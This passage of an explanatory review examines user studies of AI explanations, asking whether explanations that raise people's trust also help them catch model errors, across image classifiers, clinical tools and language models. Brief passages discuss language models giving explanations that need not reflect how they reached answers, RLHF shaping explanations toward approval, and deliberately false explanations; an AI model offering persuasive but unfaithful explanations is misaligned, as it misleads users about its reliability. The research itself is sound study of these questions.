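| Method B | 76 | 4 | 75 points | 92 |

With method A, she accepts 80% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, so her discrimination is zero and she has only become more agreeable. With method B, the rates are 95% and 20%, so the explanations are helping her notice the classifier's mistakes. If she rates her trust by how often she accepts the classifier's labels, she will give the same rating to both methods.

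Her final decisions also improve with method A, from 62 right to 68, although she has learned nothing about which labels are wrong. She improves because the classifier is usually right and she had been rejecting too many of its labels. If the classifier were right on only 30 of the 100 messages, the same change in her behaviour would reduce her right decisions from 42 to 38. An improvement in accuracy can therefore depend on how accurate the model is.

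The meal experiment had only two possible answers, so people who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had accepted its answer. With example pictures, people accepted 78% of the AI's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 41 percentage points. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 29 points.

Discrimination also has weaknesses. People often catch mistakes by using what they already know, so researchers have to compare discrimination with and without explanations. For example, an employee can see that a thank-you note isn't a complaint without a word list. Discrimination also doesn't account for how common mistakes are. If a classifier gets 99 of 100 messages right, an employee who accepts every label has zero discrimination but makes only one error. If she instead rejected the wrong label and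 49 correct ones, she would score about 51 points but make 49 errors.

### Wrong answers about birds

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is a larger test of whether explanations help people spot mistakes, with 19 studies of 50 people each. It tested Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be easier to explain. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of a picture, so its heat maps show how it reached its total. ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with patches from its training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

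In one task, participants saw a picture and an explanation of the model's prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. Most of the pictures were of birds, but the researchers also tested two of the methods on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of everyday objects and animals. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

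| Method and pictures | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

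On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people believe predictions, but their design can't show this because it had no group without explanations. People in such a group would have seen neither a name nor an explanation, so they would have had no basis for judging the prediction. Perhaps people instead tend to say yes when asked whether a prediction is right. The results do show that the explanations did little to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones.

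In another task, people saw four explanations side by side, one for each of four possible classes, and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM's heat maps of birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the model had identified the bird, but only 26% of the time when it hadn't, about the rate expected from guessing. They also said which class they thought the model had chosen, and when the model was wrong, 54% of these answers were right. So people could often tell what the model had chosen, but not that it was wrong. An explanation can help a user understand the model better without helping her judge its outputs. When the model had identified the bird, people chose correctly more often with Grad-CAM than with any of the other three methods, although Grad-CAM was nearly the worst in the table above, so even the ranking of methods by performance depends on the task.

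Participants rated their understanding of the method at an average of 3.7 out of 5 after reading about it and 3.8 after the task. Then the researchers told them how they had done, and the average fell to 3.5, which was still between "fair" and "good". Several people said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. Most would still have accepted lower accuracy to get explanations. On average, participants wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk job, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

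Perceived understanding matters because trust seems to depend on it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, written explanations raised average trust by about a quarter of a point, and a statistical analysis attributed nearly all of that rise (0.24 points) to people's feeling that they understood better. Both measures were self-reports, so the analysis can't prove that one caused the other. But if the analysis is roughly right, the explanations raised trust by making people feel they understood, and that feeling can shrink as soon as someone sees her score.

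### When the model is no better than its user

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with the model's help. The model got 87% by itself, so letting it decide alone would have given the best results. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, just as method A did for the employee.

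They therefore used models that were about as accurate as people working alone. Some crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law-school entrance exam (the LSAT) with help from a model that was right 65% of the time. Each group had about 100 people, who were all paid more for accuracy. The review tasks also had an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by accepting all of the model's answers.

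One group saw the model's answers with its confidence scores. The other assisted groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the exam questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, the model got 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence scores got 89%. People who also saw LIME's highlights for the model's answer got 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved on the confidence scores in any of the three tasks.

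This lack of change hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. On the book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes about books were easy to see, and participants may have learned from them to rely on the model less. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% of those answering exam questions.

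The researchers also tried arguing for the model's second choice whenever its confidence score was low. People agreed with the model less often on those items, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, probably because they needed to know which of the doubtful answers to reject. The model was right on 18 of the 25 reviews with low scores, so rejecting all of those answers would have corrected 7 mistakes and introduced 18 new ones.

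Participants' opinions were much more favorable. The share who found the AI's assistance useful rose from 57% with confidence scores alone to 70% with the best-written explanations on the beer reviews, from 49% to 65% on the book reviews, and from 45% to 63% on the exam questions. Bansal and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance because they hadn't planned the comparison, but three gaps of this size in groups of 100 are unlikely to be due to chance. Usefulness is not quite the same as trust, but a researcher who had only these ratings would have reported that the explanations were a clear success.

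Newer experiments have found similar gaps. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered each question three times, getting 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence in their own answers still rose at the last stage, though a third look at the question might have had the same effect. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a small study of medical diagnosis, the format of the explanations changed people's trust ratings but not their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on predictions, but much of the increase was on wrong ones.

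In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, by contrast, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 crowd workers classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. Ratings can also match performance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose performance had improved.

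### Predicting the model on new pictures

All of these decision tasks mix what people learn about the model with what they know about meals, birds or beer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, instead test how well an explanation teaches people to predict the model. Participants study K pictures along with the model's outputs and explanations of them. They then say what the model will output for new pictures, without seeing any explanations. The score is

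Utility-K = P(correct prediction after K pictures with explanations) ÷ P(correct prediction after the same pictures without explanations)

where P is the proportion of new pictures for which the person predicts the model's output, right or wrong. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. The researchers tested people after 5, 10 and 15 pictures and combined the results into one overall score, called Utility.

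They had a good reason to hide the explanations during the test. If a heat map were red whenever the model labelled an image "wolf" and blue whenever it labelled one "husky", anyone could predict the output from the colour without learning anything about how the model works.

About 30 people tried each of six heat-map methods on each of three problems. For the first problem, the researchers recreated the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the background. The second problem used a model that sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The model in the third problem confused kit foxes with red foxes so often that the researchers could show equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

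| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without explanations, last test | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Highest Utility of the six methods | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | 1.13 (Saliency, SmoothGrad) | 1.00 (Saliency) |
| Utility of Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Utility of a map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Methods significantly better than no explanation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | None |

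(Saliency maps show how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over slightly altered copies of the picture.)

The wolf result supports what Ribeiro and colleagues found with the husky classifier, using separate groups and a proper comparison. With Grad-CAM, people predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly in the last test, and they didn't have to say whether they trusted anything. In the IBM framework, their error was 15.9%, compared with 37.1% without explanations, so δ is 0.43.

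Utility scores are hard to compare across problems, though. Without explanations, people correctly predicted about 75% of the leaf outputs, averaged over the three tests, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33, less than the 1.34 Grad-CAM scored on the wolves. A ratio of errors like δ avoids this ceiling.

The map unrelated to the model is a useful control, because any picture with coloured patches might make people look harder. It scored slightly above 1 on the leaves and only slightly below 1 on the other problems. These scores give weak support to Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, though the conclusion may be true.

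A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because an accurate explanation can still leave out what the user needs. The highlighted regions looked much alike for the two kinds of fox, and Colin and colleagues suspect that this is why people did poorly. A heat map can show that the model uses the ears, but not whether it responds to their shape or how pointed they are.

Colin and colleagues also compared Utility with a formal test that measures how far the model's score drops when the highlighted pixels are removed. They found little relation between the two, and some methods that did best on the formal test were among the least useful to people. One possible reason is that faithful explanations are sometimes hard to use. Another is that the formal test measures faithfulness poorly, but checking this would require a different kind of evidence.

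### Helpful explanations that describe no model

A *high* score doesn't prove that an explanation is true either. Suppose the leaf model relies on the pattern of veins, and every leaf in the collection with that pattern also has a toothed edge. A heat map that highlighted the edges would be false, but people would learn from it that toothed leaves belong to one family and predict the model's outputs perfectly. Only test pictures that separate the two features, such as leaves with the right veins and smooth edges, would expose the error. Lakkaraju and Bastani used the same kind of substitution to hide a model's use of race from their law students.

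Decision tasks offer even less protection against explanations that don't accurately describe a model. The AI in the meal experiments was simulated, so there was no model for the ingredient lists and example pictures to describe, yet they still seem to have helped people judge the food. An explanation can do this by drawing attention to an ingredient such as butter, whether or not a model used it.

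Bansal and colleagues' review tasks give a more troubling example, because the answers came from a real model. For some groups, one of the researchers picked short, convincing phrases to highlight for each side, without deriving them from the model. For other groups, the highlights came from LIME, which tries to describe the model. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants said that the hand-picked highlights had helped them, compared with 38% for LIME's. On the book reviews, the shares were 50% and 40%. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of highlights.

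### Do explanations raise trust in the first place?

The IBM proposal assumes that good explanations will increase human confidence. Some recent experiments have found an increase. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people trusted an AI reviewer more when it explained its verdicts next to the relevant lines of code than when it gave only the verdicts. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations given as rules, visualizations and ordinary language all raised scores on a trust questionnaire.

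Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They conclude that explainability helps build trust but is not the main influence on it. Since the result is a correlation, it can't show how much adding an explanation would raise trust.

Individual studies also disagree. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability. Several found that explanations increased trust, while others found that they slowed people down, added to their mental effort or made no difference to trust. Reviews of clinicians' trust are mixed too, according to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*.

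The evidence on performance comes from separate meta-analyses. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People with an AI's answers and explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who had the AI's answers alone. The second comparison, with 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of the explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

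Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, present a more favourable result for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, with only small checks by hand. People working with AI did better than people working alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53), and this gain was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding about explanations as exploratory, because it comes from comparing experiments that also differ in their tasks and participants. The gain is also measured against people working alone, and people can achieve such a gain by simply accepting a strong model's answers.

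These meta-analyses can't show whether trust and performance rise together. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded papers that measured only people's subjective experience. Haag pooled performance, while Atf and Lewis pooled trust. A meta-analysis would have to pool experiments that recorded both trust and performance, and count correct and wrong outputs separately, to show whether explanations that raise trust also improve decisions.

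## Whether experts' confidence is a better guide

The IBM paper has two sentences on confidence, one about people in general and one about experts. Experts have an advantage, as the "patient ID" case showed. But judging an explanation takes knowledge of both the subject and the explanation method, and many experts have only one. A radiologist knows which features of a lung nodule (a small growth in the lung) suggest cancer, but may not know how to read a chart of Shapley values. A data scientist may read the chart easily without knowing whether a nodule's outline matters.

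Most of the law students who judged the bail classifier trusted it after seeing a false explanation, even though they knew the subject. The engineer who improved the wafer yield also knew his subject, but he could check his conclusions against the wafers. The studies below examine whether experts' confidence is a good guide when they cannot check their conclusions this way.

### Data scientists and their own tools

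Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether people who work with machine learning can use the explanation tools made for them. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. Then they planted those problems in 1994 census data and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

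Eleven other data scientists explored the data and a model, each using one of two tools. One tool plots a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so its curves show exactly what the model does. The other tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values to explain a model that people can't read directly.

On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the eleven questioned the spike at 38. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted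 the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw false charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the *model* was reasonable, but not significantly less confident that the *explanations* were. They were also just as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds of people rated it as ready.

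A researcher who compared the two sets of charts by people's confidence in the model would have picked the correct ones, which counts in favour of the IBM proposal. But people lost confidence in the model when only the charts had changed. They had no way of knowing this, and they would have been right to doubt the model if it really had relied on the features at the top of the false charts. Their confidence in the explanations, which is closer to the wording that the IBM group kept in 2018, did not indicate that anything was wrong with the charts.

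When the researchers asked people in the survey what the score on each type of chart meant, between 48% and 55% of the answers showed no understanding, and no more than 6% were fully accurate. Even so, people's confidence in their own understanding was a fairly good guide to how well they answered factual questions about the charts, with a correlation of 0.49. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and were also more confident that they understood them. But with the correct charts, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their confidence that the explanations or the model were reasonable. So the difference in accuracy showed up in people's ratings of their own understanding, which the IBM proposal doesn't use.

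People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less confident in both the explanations and the model. The correlations between experience and confidence are weak (−0.17 and −0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call them strong, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. Still, the more experienced people had good reason to doubt, because the data contained planted errors. If the pattern holds more widely, an explanation method could get a better confidence score just by being tested on less experienced people.

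### Sleep specialists and an AI assistant

Most adults know something about census data on income. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, instead studied specialists doing their normal work. Eight professional sleep scorers, each with at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics, marked arousals in overnight recordings. An arousal is a brief disruption of sleep that shows up in the brain's electrical activity, and doctors use the number per hour to help diagnose sleep disorders.

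The scorers worked with an AI that suggested where arousals began. In some sessions it gave only its suggestions, while in others it also showed its confidence scores and marked the signals and moments that had supposedly mattered most. Scorers saw the suggestions either from the start or only after marking the recording by hand.

| | Unexplained AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in its predictions, out of 10 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
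| Median session, AI available from the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Median session, AI used to check manual scoring | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Scorers' accuracy, AI available from the start | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Scorers' accuracy, AI used to check manual scoring | 0.52 | 0.59 |

(Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of a scorer's marks that were right with the share of arousals the scorer found. A perfect score is 1. The standard is the set of expert annotations that the AI had learned from.)

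The scorers rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so on average they trusted the explained AI slightly more than themselves. The difference of 0.4 is only about three points in total across the eight scorers. The gap between the explained and unexplained AI is larger, and if we measure trust as a shortfall from 10, the explanations have a δ of 0.44.

It is much less clear that the explanations improved accuracy. Scorers did better with them when checking manual work, but slightly worse when the AI was available from the start. Kraft and colleagues divide each score by the AI's score on the same recording and find that explanations improved performance by about 18% on average and 30% in the checking sessions. But each of the four conditions used one patient's recording for all eight scorers, so differences between the patients could explain some or all of the improvement.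 Dividing by the AI's score doesn't fully correct for this, because a recording can be hard for people without being hard for the AI.

Even the benefit of having the AI at all depends on what counts as a correct mark. In the checking sessions, with and without explanations combined, the scorers' accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.56 by the standard that the AI had learned from. The researchers also built a consensus from the scorers' own unaided marks and the original annotations. By that standard, accuracy was 0.57 both before and after. In total, the eight scorers gained 101 correct marks and 273 wrong ones after seeing the AI's suggestions. (The consensus is a shaky standard itself, because the scorers' unaided marks agreed only slightly more than chance would produce.)

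One scorer seems to have trusted the AI far too much. This person wrote that it had marked 95% correctly, and accepted most of its suggestions. The 95% figure may have been accurate in one sense, since the AI found 73 of the 76 arousals in the consensus, but it also marked 137 places where the consensus had none. After the scorer saw its suggestions, their wrong marks rose from 156 to 236, the most of anyone. In a later session with the unexplained AI, the same scorer looked only at the places it had suggested and finished in five minutes. The AI did well on that recording, so this scorer's total count was the most accurate of the eight. A good result like this could easily strengthen someone's trust in a habit that could fail on other recordings.

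### When the model is wrong

A more direct test of experts' confidence is to give them wrong predictions on purpose. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists, four of them senior, to judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. A model gave a prediction for each nodule, and half of these predictions were wrong.

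The model's explanations use terms familiar to radiologists, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its edge is. For 12 of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the prediction. For another 12, they also saw the model's scores for these attributes, and for the last 12 they saw the scores along with example images of each attribute.

The radiologists were "rather confident" in the model when it was right, however much explanation they saw. When it was wrong, their confidence in it tended to rise as the explanations became fuller. Their own diagnoses became more accurate with fuller explanations if the model was right. If it was wrong, the scores alone made little difference, but the scores and images together made the diagnoses less accurate. A metric based on the radiologists' confidence would therefore have credited the explanations mostly for cases in which they did not help or did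 harm.

The study is small, with only 36 judgements of wrong predictions for each version, and Gallée and colleagues present the results as charts without significance tests. Each version also used different nodules, some of which may have been harder than others. The radiologists saw one flat image of each nodule instead of the three-dimensional view they normally use, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model. But the results agree with Bansal and colleagues' findings on beer reviews and exam questions.

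A much larger experiment tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a biased model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran it in 2022 and early 2023 and published it in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

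Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The explanations therefore reduced the error rate from about 24% to a little under 23%, a δ of roughly 0.94. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell significantly, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations didn't significantly help. That result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but clinicians couldn't rely on the explanations to protect them from the model's bias.

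In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Knowing the subject wasn't enough here, because a doctor who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray may know what disease looks like in that part of the lung and still not realise that the patch is a sign of a biased model.

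Other experiments have had better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists used an AI system to diagnose melanoma. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a significant improvement. But individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when explanations were added, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM's heat maps highly for trust. It rated only eight studies, about one in six,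 as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on clinicians is still limited.

### Familiar reasons and good reasons

An expert who reads an explanation compares it with what she already believes about the subject. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the usual aim of interpretability as a match between how the user expects a system to behave and how it actually behaves. Unless the expert also checks the system's behaviour, her approval is evidence only that the explanation matches her beliefs.

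Approval of this kind can still be useful. Suppose a hospital is considering 100 diagnostic models, 80 of them sound, and has a true explanation of each. A specialist approves every model whose reasons look familiar to her. If 90% of the sound models and 40% of the unsound ones have familiar reasons, she approves 72 sound models and 8 unsound ones. This raises the share of sound models from 80% of the original set to 90% of those she approves. Her knowledge makes the hospital's choice safer because familiar reasons in her field are more often good ones.

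But she has also rejected 8 sound models because they rely on patterns she doesn't know. These could be the most valuable ones, since she might have learned something from them. And she has approved 8 unsound models whose reasons she recognised. Such a model might use a nodule's roundness and edges, as any radiologist would, but weigh them badly.

Her approval becomes less useful if designers make every explanation look familiar. Suppose 95% of the sound models and 90% of the unsound ones then seem reasonable to her. She approves 94 models instead of 80, so the explanations have improved by the confidence metric. But only 81% of the approved models are sound, which is hardly better than choosing at random. The radiologists in Gallée and colleagues' study liked the explanations partly because the explanations used the same criteria as radiologists do, but they used those criteria even when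 the model was wrong.

Clinicians seem to favour familiar reasons. Kraft and colleagues cite a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clinicians' trust often increases when explanations fit their medical intuition. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts diagnosed five people who had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither, and then judged a model's diagnosis and its reasons. The model was right in all five cases, but the experts called its diagnosis wrong in 15% of their responses, and in another 14% they accepted the diagnosis but rejected the reasons.

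The experts may have been right about the model's reasons, because a model can make a correct diagnosis for bad ones. The explanation may also have described the model inaccurately, or the model may have used a real pattern that the experts didn't know. The experts' own diagnoses were wrong in 12 of 55 cases, so their disagreement with the model wasn't strong evidence against it. Any of these possibilities could have led to a low confidence rating, so the rating wouldn't have shown which one applied.

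Experts don't always reject unfamiliar reasons, though. According to the explanations in the sleep study, breathing and pulse mattered most to the AI, although clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain's electrical activity. One scorer remarked that the AI used very different data from what a person normally looks at, and another wanted it to give more weight to brain activity. Yet the scorers rated the explanations' plausibility at 8.5 out of 10, and all eight said they understood them completely. Perhaps they thought the AI might have found a useful pattern. But Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation method may have produced misleading results for some signals, so we can't tell from the scorers' trust whether the AI relied on breathing and pulse.

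People can also make an unfamiliar reason feel familiar by inventing a story for it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one person thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, who had seen the false charts, described the features of a high earner and concluded that the result "makes actual sense". Expertise may make this easier, since someone who knows a subject well can usually think of a mechanism that would connect two things.

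A fair test of experts would therefore need false explanations that sound right to them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes part of such a test. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons an AI gave for its recommended insulin doses without telling the clinicians. The researchers scored the effect by combining the accuracy of the clinicians' doses with their confidence, which is better than measuring confidence alone. But experts had first checked the shuffled reasons to make sure none matched a plausible clinical situation, even a rare one, so the test left out the false explanations most likely to fool clinicians.

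## User studies of explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations discussed so far came from a separate procedure such as LIME or from the researchers, but a language model can write explanations of its own outputs. Suppose the shop replaces its complaints classifier with a language model, and the employee asks why it labelled a message a complaint. The model might write, "The customer reports a late delivery and a broken lid." She can understand this at once, which is an advantage over a chart of Shapley values.

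But the sentence only gives reasons for the label. A model that had relied on the order number could have produced the same sentence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" in this sense, to mean the details a language model gives to support its answer, and doesn't assume that these details describe how the model reached it.

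Developers also often train language models on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers from the model they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Developers don't adjust LIME's word lists in this way. People's approval, which is close to confidence, may therefore have shaped a language model's explanations before researchers measure users' confidence in them.

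Most of the studies below test the second sense of "correct" by recording whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A few are also relevant to the first sense, whether the explanation is true of the model.

### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence scores. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence scores, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

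One of the two measures was calibration error. The researchers sorted the answers into bands by how confident people were, and calculated

Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence in the band − share of the band that was right|

Suppose the employee is 90% confident in each of 60 answers and gets 42 (70%) right. She is 60% confident in each of another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points.

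People's calibration error was much larger than the models' in all three cases. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people were too confident. The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence scores, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 50%. Someone who knew roughly how well these models usually perform could still have overestimated them here.

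The other measure avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' confidence scores reached 75% for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 78% for GPT-4o. The confidence of people who read the explanations reached only 59%, 60% and 59%, respectively. The models' scores contained information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people.

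In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. Other answers came with no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with none.

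Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than without reasons (57%), and the data favoured "no difference" by about four to one. Both scores are low partly because the researchers had attached "I am sure" and "I am not sure" to answers regardless of the confidence score. Anyone using human confidence as the metric could therefore improve a method's score by asking the model to write more, without helping people judge its answers.

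Steyvers and colleagues also found a way to make people's confidence more accurate. They kept only the cases from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the confidence score, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low score. People did better on both measures in these cases. The improvement came from a few words about certainty, not from the reasons given for the answer.

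Even then, people's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects well enough to find a better answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues properly compared answers with explanations to answers without them. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them responses from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources, and each person saw responses of every kind.

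Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Explanations and sources had opposite effects on wrong answers, but both made people more confident in their own final answers, raised their ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, and made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A researcher with only these ratings could not have known that sources protected people from mistakes and explanations did the reverse. This confidence was in the person's own answer and not in Theta, so it is not quite the quantity that Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed, although people had formed those answers with Theta's help.

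In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people compared responses from systems that look up documents before answering, and chose the ones they found more trustworthy. Their choices didn't always match the quality of the responses. Naming sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People mostly ignored the sources on subjective questions.

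Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied less on the answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they also treated contradictions as a warning sign.

Three explanations is a small sample, and because the contradictions arose naturally, those questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments in which people reacted to faults they could see. It also means that a badly written explanation can be more useful than a polished one. If a developer trained the model to avoid contradictions in its explanations without correcting its wrong answers, people would probably find it more convincing and make more mistakes with it.

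### False explanations shown alone and side by side

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being a news reporter who uses AI assistants to help choose a headline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied the headlines in 11 styles of response. In some styles, the model explained its reasoning before or after the headline. In others, the researchers had instructed it to give a false explanation. One style gave no reasons and only claimed that the assistant had thought carefully, much like the placebo notes in the nutrition app.

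People first saw the responses one at a time and rated their agreement with "I trust this assistant" on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4, and the ratings did not differ significantly between styles, including the deliberately false explanations. People then saw groups of responses together and ranked them by trustworthiness, and nearly all the differences between styles were significant. They ranked the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above the response that only claimed careful thought.

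We can't yet conclude from this study that people can detect false explanations when they have something to compare them with. Sharma and colleagues point out that they had to assume the ordinary explanations reflected the model's reasoning, which they could not check, so both kinds may have been false. The explanations written to order may also have been less relevant or more awkward, and people could have noticed that without knowing anything about the model. The task also had no right answer, since a headline is largely a matter of taste.

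The false explanations scored about as well as the rest when people rated explanations one at a time, but ranked lower when people compared them. So a score based on trust can depend on whether people see the same explanations alone or together. Outside experiments, people usually see one response at a time, so the ratings are probably the better guide to how users will react.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

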